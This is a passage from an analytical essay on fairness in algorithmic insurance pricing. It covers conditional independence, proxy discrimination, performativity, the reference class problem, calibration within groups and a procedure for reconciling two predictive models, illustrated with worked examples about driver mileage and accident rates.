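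Fröhlich and Williamson suggest applying both ideas to machine learning, but the ideas will fit some uses much better than others. A bank that ignores risk may lose its safest borrowers to a competitor. But a defendant can't move her case to a court with a more favorable algorithm, so adverse selection is no reason for the court to score her by risk.

### Pricing on mileage alone

For practice, Fröhlich and Williamson suggest sorting the recorded features. Let X_R be those for which a model may hold people responsible and X_NR those for which it may not. Designers can leave other features unsorted. The requirement is conditional independence:

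Ŷ ⊥ X_NR | X_R

Among people with the same X_R, predictions must have the same distribution regardless of X_NR. The model may use the unsorted features only if its predictions still meet this condition.

If mileage is in X_R and group membership is in X_NR, the mileage-only prices of 3.6% and 14.4% meet the condition. Group A pays 7.2% on average and group B pays 11.7%, because three quarters of B's drivers have high mileage, compared with a third of A's. At these prices, 13.2 units move from A to B.

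The condition rules out little by itself. An insurer could swap the two prices, charging 14.4% for low mileage and 3.6% for high, and still meet the condition and raise 90 units. Fröhlich and Williamson rely on calibration to exclude such results, and say calibration comes "practically for free" when a model minimises error. That is true for the two mileage classes, but the mileage prices still fail calibration by groups. Whenever X_NR still helps to predict losses among people with the same X_R, the designer has to give up either the condition or calibration by groups.

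The mileage prices have a subtler fault. In each group, high mileage triples the accident rate, from 3% to 9% in A and from 6% to 18% in B, but high-mileage drivers pay four times as much. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, explain how this happens. If D is the protected attribute, a price based on the other features X alone is

E[Y | X = x] = Σ_d E[Y | X = x, D = d] · P(D = d | X = x).

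For high mileage, that is 0.4 × 9% + 0.6 × 18% = 14.4%. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of A and B among high-mileage drivers, so the price contains a guess about each driver's group, even though the insurer never looked at the group itself. Lindholm and colleagues call this proxy discrimination. They replace the weights with the groups' shares of the whole pool, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives prices of 4.2% and 12.6%. These are the prices that fell 6 units short in the earlier example, and scaling them up to cover the claims gives 4.5% and 13.5%. High mileage now triples the price, just as it triples the risk, and 15 units move from A to B.

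Both price lists satisfy conditional independence, since all drivers with the same mileage pay the same. The condition therefore can't detect the problem, and neither can the usual group criteria. Lindholm and colleagues call a price free of proxy discrimination if it would stay the same in a pool that differed only in how the protected attribute is associated with the other features. They prove that such a price need not satisfy independence, error balance or sufficiency. In their example, expected claims depend only on age, and the women in the pool average 35 years old and the men 45. Pricing by age involves no guess about gender, but the men pay more on average.

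A price can also satisfy independence and still discriminate by proxy. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which independence holds only because the model's estimate of the protected attribute exactly cancels a difference that the other features would have produced. A regulator therefore can't prevent proxy discrimination by demanding equal price distributions across groups. The remedy for proxy discrimination is awkward because the insurer needs data on the attribute it may not use in its prices. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) notes that Lindholm and colleagues have since worked on measuring proxy discrimination from the variance of prices.

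All of this assumes that the features have already been sorted. Lindholm and colleagues leave the sorting to law or social norms, while Fröhlich and Williamson want a "reflexive process of inquiry" and add that one can "side step" the choice by favouring solidarity. That last remark is hard to accept on their own definitions, because material responsibility means bearing the cost, and a flat premium also decides who bears it. A flat premium spares the designer from sorting features only because it puts all of them in X_NR. At 9% each, low-mileage drivers pay 45 units and claim 18. The other 27 units, 3 of which come from low-mileage drivers in B, go to B's high-mileage drivers. Someone who thinks people should pay for their mileage will find this unfair.

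*Measuring the right thing* (2025) offers another shortcut, which is to decide by the purpose of the insurance. On this view, health insurance is often meant to provide risk solidarity, while car insurance is meant to provide only chance solidarity and so, as Baumann and Loi argued, should meet sufficiency. This describes existing schemes quite well, but it doesn't explain why the two should have different purposes. Part of the answer is presumably that people think of illness as something that happens to them and of driving as something they do, which raises the question of control again.

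### Prices that change people

Prices also affect the risks they are based on. Suppose the insurer charges by mileage, and 100 of B's high-mileage drivers respond by driving less. If mileage causes accidents and their claim rate falls from 18% to 6%, total claims drop from 90 to 78. The insurer must then reset its prices to 4% for low mileage and 13.5% for high. Low-mileage drivers who changed nothing now pay more, because the newcomers to their class are riskier than its average. If mileage were only a correlate, like the vampire novels, claims would stay at 90, the low-mileage price would rise to 6%, and mileage would become a worse predictor of claims.

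This is the causal side of performativity. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that a person who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. Fröhlich and Williamson also stress a constitutive side, in which a category helps to create the group it names. Their example is the census, where officials introduce a label to count people, and the people it covers can come to see themselves as a group. Such categories shape the data a model learns from, and the model's predictions then affect people. When the data reflect past injustice and people can't change the feature in question, accurate prices may prolong the injustice.

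For these reasons they reject what the political scientist Brian Glenn called "the myth of the actuary", the belief that insurers simply measure a reality that exists independently of them. They even avoid the word "bias", because it suggests an undistorted reality behind the data. This goes further than their examples require. People chose to sort drivers by mileage and group, but once they have done so, an insurer can be right or wrong about how many accidents B's high-mileage drivers have. It can also measure how drivers respond to its prices. The examples do show that an accurate count does not justify the categories or what the insurer does with the result.

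Williamson (2026) extends the criticism of neutrality in *The rhetoric of machine learning*, arguing that machine learning is "inherently rhetorical", a means of persuasion. In an earlier talk of the same title, Williamson (2024) asked for systems that leave "some room for disagreement" and include a record of how people made the data.

### Who should decide

Narayanan doubts that fairness is a property of an algorithm. An algorithm is one part of a larger system that includes officials, rules and the people they judge, and you can't tell much from its statistical properties about what happens to those people. When courts in Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did, not because of the scores themselves. Within any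 one county, both groups saw similar increases in release. Narayanan thinks that calling the algorithm fair or unfair in such a case is effectively a category error.

Insurance is less exposed to this objection than criminal justice, because the price applies to the customer directly, without a judge's decision in between. But Narayanan also complains that attention to disparities crowds out other questions, and this is true of insurance too. A price list could satisfy any fairness criterion and still leave the poorest drivers unable to afford cover.

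He also gives a reason to doubt that anyone can sort features into X_R and X_NR in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators can't rank their values in the abstract, and that they find out what they prefer only by comparing actual policies. If Lindblom was right, people may find it easier to choose between a transfer of 13.2 units and the flat premium's transfer of 24 than to decide whether mileage is under a driver's control.

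Narayanan would leave the choice to democratic politics in a broad sense, including public debate as well as elections. In 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, and he thinks no scholarly definition of fairness can settle how much of that gap Amazon should close. Fröhlich and Williamson say only that engineers can't decide such things alone. Their own cases give reason to be cautious about public opinion, which spared smokers for two decades and, if Daniels was right, made insurers harsher towards people with HIV. But legislators also forbade Massachusetts life insurers to price by race in 1884, a ban to which the industry's statistician objected.

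## Whether an individual has a risk of their own

Fröhlich and Williamson think that no insurer, however much data it collects, can keep the promise of personalised insurance that every driver will pay for her own risk. They argue that probabilities come from groups, so a price for one person always depends on whom the insurer counts as similar to her.

### One accident and ninety claims

An insurer with 1,000 independent policies, each with a 9% chance of a claim for one unit, expects 90 claims, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 9. In roughly 19 years out of 20 it will pay between 72 and 108 claims, so 0.09 units per policy is a good forecast of its costs. But each policyholder loses either one unit or nothing.

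Fröhlich and Williamson take this asymmetry from a 2020 article by Frezal and Barry, who argue that the expected loss suits the insurer's accounts but is not necessarily a fair price for the person insured. They also quote the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham: "No one has a true expected loss."

An insurer can learn very little about individual risks from total claims. In the driver pool from the earlier sections, accident rates run from 3% to 18%, but the expected total is still 90 and the standard deviation is 8.8. An insurer who looked only at the total could hardly distinguish this pool from one in which every driver had a 9% risk.

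The asymmetry alone doesn't make the expected loss meaningless to a customer, though. A driver who learns that people like her crash twice as often as she thought has a better reason to buy cover. With a 9% chance of an accident each year, she can expect four or five over 50 years, with a standard deviation of two, so her own accidents average out a little over time. The case against individual risk needs a further argument about where the 9% comes from.

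### No single right group

Fröhlich and Williamson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaving aside personal degrees of belief, a probability is a frequency in some group of cases, the reference class.
2. Every person belongs to many such groups with different frequencies, and none of them is uniquely right.
3. Degrees of belief are unfit for decisions that affect people.
4. So the individual risk that perfect actuarial fairness aims at has "no sound conceptual basis".

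A high-mileage driver in group B belongs to a group with an accident rate of 15% and to a mileage class with a rate of 14.4%. The insurer could combine the two, which gives a rate of 18%. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the reference class problem, recommended a similar approach, using the narrowest class with reliable data. But as the insurer combines more features, the classes soon have too few drivers to provide reliable data. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of drivers in the pool.

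Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle from legal philosophy. Only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid to get in. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian, and nobody else belongs to both smaller groups. (The numbers actually give Alfred away. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so the one person in both groups must have paid. With one more paying spectator the puzzle stands.)

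Some reference classes are still plainly worse than others, and evidence can rule out many of them even when several remain. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, who was a member of a club in Washington where most attendants were black and few members were. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so whether he wore one was a much better basis for her judgment than his race.

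E[Y | X = x] is still a well-defined average once the insurer has fixed the population and the features, and Fröhlich and Williamson use it to define perfect actuarial fairness. But they object to reading it as a fact about the person who has those features. For a low-mileage driver in group B, this average is 15% until the insurer records mileage and 6% afterwards, although nothing about her has changed.

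*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that if a fair premium has to equal the individual's own risk, nobody can test whether a premium is fair.

### Degrees of belief

An underwriter could also judge how likely a particular driver is to crash. That degree of belief concerns one person and seems to need no group. Fröhlich and Williamson dismiss this option in half a sentence and a footnote, where they call it "objectionable" to set premiums this way when people's welfare is at stake. The objection is intuitive, since few people want their premium set by an underwriter's hunch, but they don't argue for it.

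However, underwriters can check their judgements against outcomes, and Fröhlich and Williamson note that calibration works with either view of probability. If 9% of the customers an underwriter rates at 9% make a claim, the underwriter is calibrated in the same sense as a model. There is also a long tradition of defining fair prices without objective risks. Heras, Pradier and Teira trace the idea of equality in risk back to the sixteenth century and find that one of its two historical interpretations rested on subjective uncertainty. *A contractarian approach to actuarial fairness* (2024) defends a modern version, in which a fair price is whatever the two parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the event.

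This shows that one can doubt that individuals have risks of their own without favoring solidarity. But it fits car insurance poorly, because insurers know far more than drivers about accident rates but less about each driver's habits.

Treating probabilities as degrees of belief would not make perfect actuarial fairness defensible. Two underwriters can hold different beliefs about the same driver, so the probability describes the underwriter at least as much as the driver. Fröhlich and Williamson could have dropped their third premise and kept most of their conclusion.

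They also leave out the view that chances are physical tendencies. If the world isn't deterministic, a driver may have a definite chance of crashing this year. Roth and Tolbert allow for this possibility but point out that such a chance can't be learned from finite data. It is therefore safer to conclude that no insurer can find out a driver's true risk than that the idea of a true risk has no basis.

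### The hidden collective

Fröhlich and Williamson argue that a machine learning model still relies on a group even when it makes a different prediction for every customer, but the group is harder to see. They describe a neural network as computing by similarity. It predicts a driver's risk from what happened to drivers with similar records, and nobody can easily inspect what counts as similar. They call these other drivers the "hidden collective".

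In simpler methods the dependence is easy to write down. An insurer could predict

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if past driver i had an accident and the weight wᵢ(x) depends on how closely that driver resembles the new customer. If the 50 most similar drivers get a weight of 1/50 each and the rest get zero, the "personal" prediction is the accident rate of a group of 50. A neural network has no such simple formula, but its predictions also change if other people's accidents change.

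Even with telematics, an insurer can learn how much hard braking adds to a driver's risk only from many drivers' accidents. One driver's own history is too short, since with a 9% chance of an accident each year, she would have about one in a decade.

Fröhlich and Williamson credit the computer scientist Reuben Binns with the point that "individual fairness", which requires a model to treat similar people similarly, also depends on comparison with others and so isn't really individual. Justice in the Aristotelian tradition, as they read it, goes further and requires judging people as individuals, not by data about somebody else.

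Probably no one can meet that standard. Doctors and judges also learn from earlier cases, and Fröhlich and Williamson leave open how far human decision makers can do better than a model. Complaints about particular kinds of group data seem stronger. Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues (2025), in *Comment and Reply*, discuss COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants that drew on a 137-item questionnaire. Some items concerned the defendant's neighbourhood or whether a parent had been in prison. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, two of the contributors, find it unfair to rate a defendant as riskier because of a parent's imprisonment, however well that predicts reoffending. One can agree with them without rejecting every inference from other people's records.

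### Organising against a score

People who can't see the groups behind their scores may also find it harder to organise. Fröhlich and Williamson cite the sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman, who compared American car insurance with consumer credit. Insurers traditionally grouped customers by age, sex, marital status and a few other characteristics, so a young unmarried man was grouped with others like him. Lenders added up points for many attributes, so two borrowers could have the same score and nothing else in common. Campaigns against sex discrimination persisted for years in insurance but faded in credit soon after scoring arrived in the mid-1970s.

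However, a federal law against discrimination in lending had just come in, and it could also explain why the protests faded. Krippner and Hirschman answer that scoring allowed discrimination to continue by other means, and that feminists understood this at the time. The explanations are hard to separate with only two industries in one country to compare.

Fourcade and Healy also object that scores create new groups. Credit scores only run from 300 to 850, so millions of Americans share each one, and labels such as "subprime" are simple enough for people to organise around. In their reply, Krippner and Hirschman withdraw their earlier claim that scoring aims to give everyone a unique score. They now say that the combination of attributes behind the score is unique. They accept that subprime borrowers might organise, but think this less likely than for groups with a fixed place in society.

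A hidden group can become political once somebody uncovers it, as happened with Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories. Facebook inferred these from behaviour, such as the music people liked, and advertisers could use them to choose who saw housing advertisements. After the news site ProPublica exposed this in 2016, civil rights groups took legal action, and in 2019 Facebook removed the option for housing and other sensitive areas. But the ethnic groups involved already had names and organisations, unlike drivers whom a model groups together for braking late on short trips.

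### Choosing the group on moral grounds

Fröhlich and Williamson would rather choose the group openly. They draw on work by Friedman to suggest treating a reference class as a class of solidarity, a set of people who share responsibility for one another's bad luck. Society can then choose a class for moral reasons instead of looking for the one right class. Even treating accidents as random becomes partly a moral choice, because it amounts to saying that "anyone of us could have had the accident".

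Choosing a class out of solidarity is a good way to decide who shares a loss, but a poor way to estimate how large the loss will be. The disaster pool Fair Inc handles the two separately. If insurers there estimated flood costs from one broad class, they couldn't tell which homes needed the subsidy. A class chosen out of solidarity is even less useful to a patient deciding about surgery, because she wants the most informative one.

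### What a calibrated score means

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) uses the reference class problem to argue that calibration within groups does not make scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu's reason is that people belong to many groups at once. Many philosophers and computer scientists defend calibration within groups on the ground that it does give scores the same meaning, a view Hu calls the Same Meaning picture.

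Suppose 400 drivers all pay a premium based on a 10% accident risk. Among them are 100 young men with 15 accidents, 100 older men with 5, 100 young women with 5 and 100 older women with 15. Men and women both have a 10% accident rate, and so do young and older drivers. The premium is therefore calibrated by sex and by age, but young men crash three times as often as young women.

The insurer could check all four combinations, but its customers also belong to other groups. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can group together exactly the people it is wrong about.

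That last requirement is very strict. Nobody can tell in advance which drivers will crash, so it seems unreasonable to fault an insurer for missing them. A fairer requirement is calibration for every group that the insurer can identify in advance and that is large enough to measure. Even this doesn't restore the Same Meaning picture, because people with the same score can still differ greatly within the smallest group the insurer can check.

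Hu's argument also weakens Baumann and Loi's comparison of insurance with bread, in which people who pay the same should get the same cover whatever their group. The 10% premium meets their criterion for men and women, but young men get three times as much cover for their money as young women. Calibration can still show that an insurer systematically overcharges a group, but not that any member pays for her own risk, so on this point Hu strengthens Fröhlich and Williamson's case.

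### Making two models agree

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no statistical solution for a single prediction. But insurers and hospitals make thousands of predictions, and one might fear that the arbitrariness adds up. Two models could pass every check and still disagree about a large share of the population, leaving no good reason to act on one of them instead of the other. Roth and Tolbert show that nobody has to remain in this position, using a procedure that Roth had published with colleagues in 2023:

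1. Choose a tolerance ε and find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If these people make up less than a share ε of the population, stop.
2. Split them into those for whom the first model predicts the higher risk and those for whom the second does. At least one of these sets contains ε/2 of the population or more.
3. Measure the actual rate in that set. The models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be more than ε/2 away from the actual rate.
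4. Correct that model's predictions for the set, which lowers its average squared error by an amount of order ε³.
5. Start again with the corrected models.

The squared error can't fall below zero, so the procedure ends after a number of rounds of order 1/ε³ at most.

Suppose one model prices the driver pool by group and the other by mileage, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. For A's 200 high-mileage drivers, the group model predicts 5% and the mileage model 14.4%. For B's 100 low-mileage drivers, they predict 15% and 3.6%. Both gaps exceed the tolerance. The actual rate for these drivers in A is 9%, and both predictions are too far off, so the procedure moves both to 9%. The actual rate for these drivers in B is 6%, so the procedure moves the group model's prediction from 15% to 6% but leaves the mileage model's 3.6%, which is just close enough. The models now differ by at most 2.4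 points for any driver, so the procedure stops.

Both models have improved, but they still predict rates of 15% and 14.4% for B's high-mileage drivers, whose actual rate is 18%. Two models can agree about a group and both be wrong. An insurer that also checks this group will find the error, and the method can include as many extra groups as the data allow.

Roth and Tolbert estimate what the procedure requires for two models with an average squared error of at most 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence. Leaving out constant factors, it needs about 800 rounds and 34,000 records, however many features each record contains. But a tolerance of 5 percentage points is often far too coarse for insurance. The thatched and tiled houses in the opening example had fire risks of 1.5% and 0.5%, so a model could swap the two risks and stay within the tolerance. With a tolerance of half a percentage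 point and an average squared error of at most 0.01, the same formula gives about 34 million records.

As Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, this does not affect Fröhlich and Williamson's claim about individuals. But it does weaken the related practical worry, because where data are plentiful, the choice between two models need not make much difference to most people.

### An 87% risk of breast cancer

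In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defends individual risks without claiming that they exist in the world to be discovered. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, in which someone selects some facts about the situation and a model turns them into a number. This is true even of dice, where we ignore everything except their symmetry. Choosing a reference class doesn't determine the number, since two mortality tables can give different risks for the same class of people.

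The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. The statistician Philip Dawid asked whether she was right to treat it as her individual risk. Höltgen answers that she was, as long as we understand that the risk depends on the doctors' method and is not an objective property of hers.

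Höltgen holds that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people can choose a method that should be calibrated on the cases they care about. If the method's predictions add up to the right number of events among cases that matter equally to them, people can work out in advance how well a policy will do overall. A good record is some evidence that the predictions will keep adding up correctly. For example, if a method is off by 20 points on average across a large population, fewer than 1 in 200 of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 5 points.

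An insurer with thousands of similar policies is in this position, but a patient is not. Höltgen concedes that we cannot hope for calibration in a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and suggests more caution there. He cites Fröhlich and Williamson for the same asymmetry in insurance. He still thinks a method's good record gives the patient some reason to trust a single prediction.

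The two positions are closer than they look, because Höltgen also denies that probabilities are properties of people. He disagrees only with the claim that individual risk has no sound basis. He seems to be right, since a number from a known method with a good record does have a sound basis. But perfect actuarial fairness requires each customer to have a risk that doesn't depend on the insurer's method, and neither account provides one.

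Höltgen's solution to the reference class problem works best when everyone cares about the same cases. Jolie and her doctors presumably wanted the same thing from the 87% figure, but drivers and insurers often want different things from a risk estimate. In group B, a low-mileage driver will want the insurer to consider mileage, while her high-mileage neighbour will want it ignored. Both ways of pricing are calibrated for the group.
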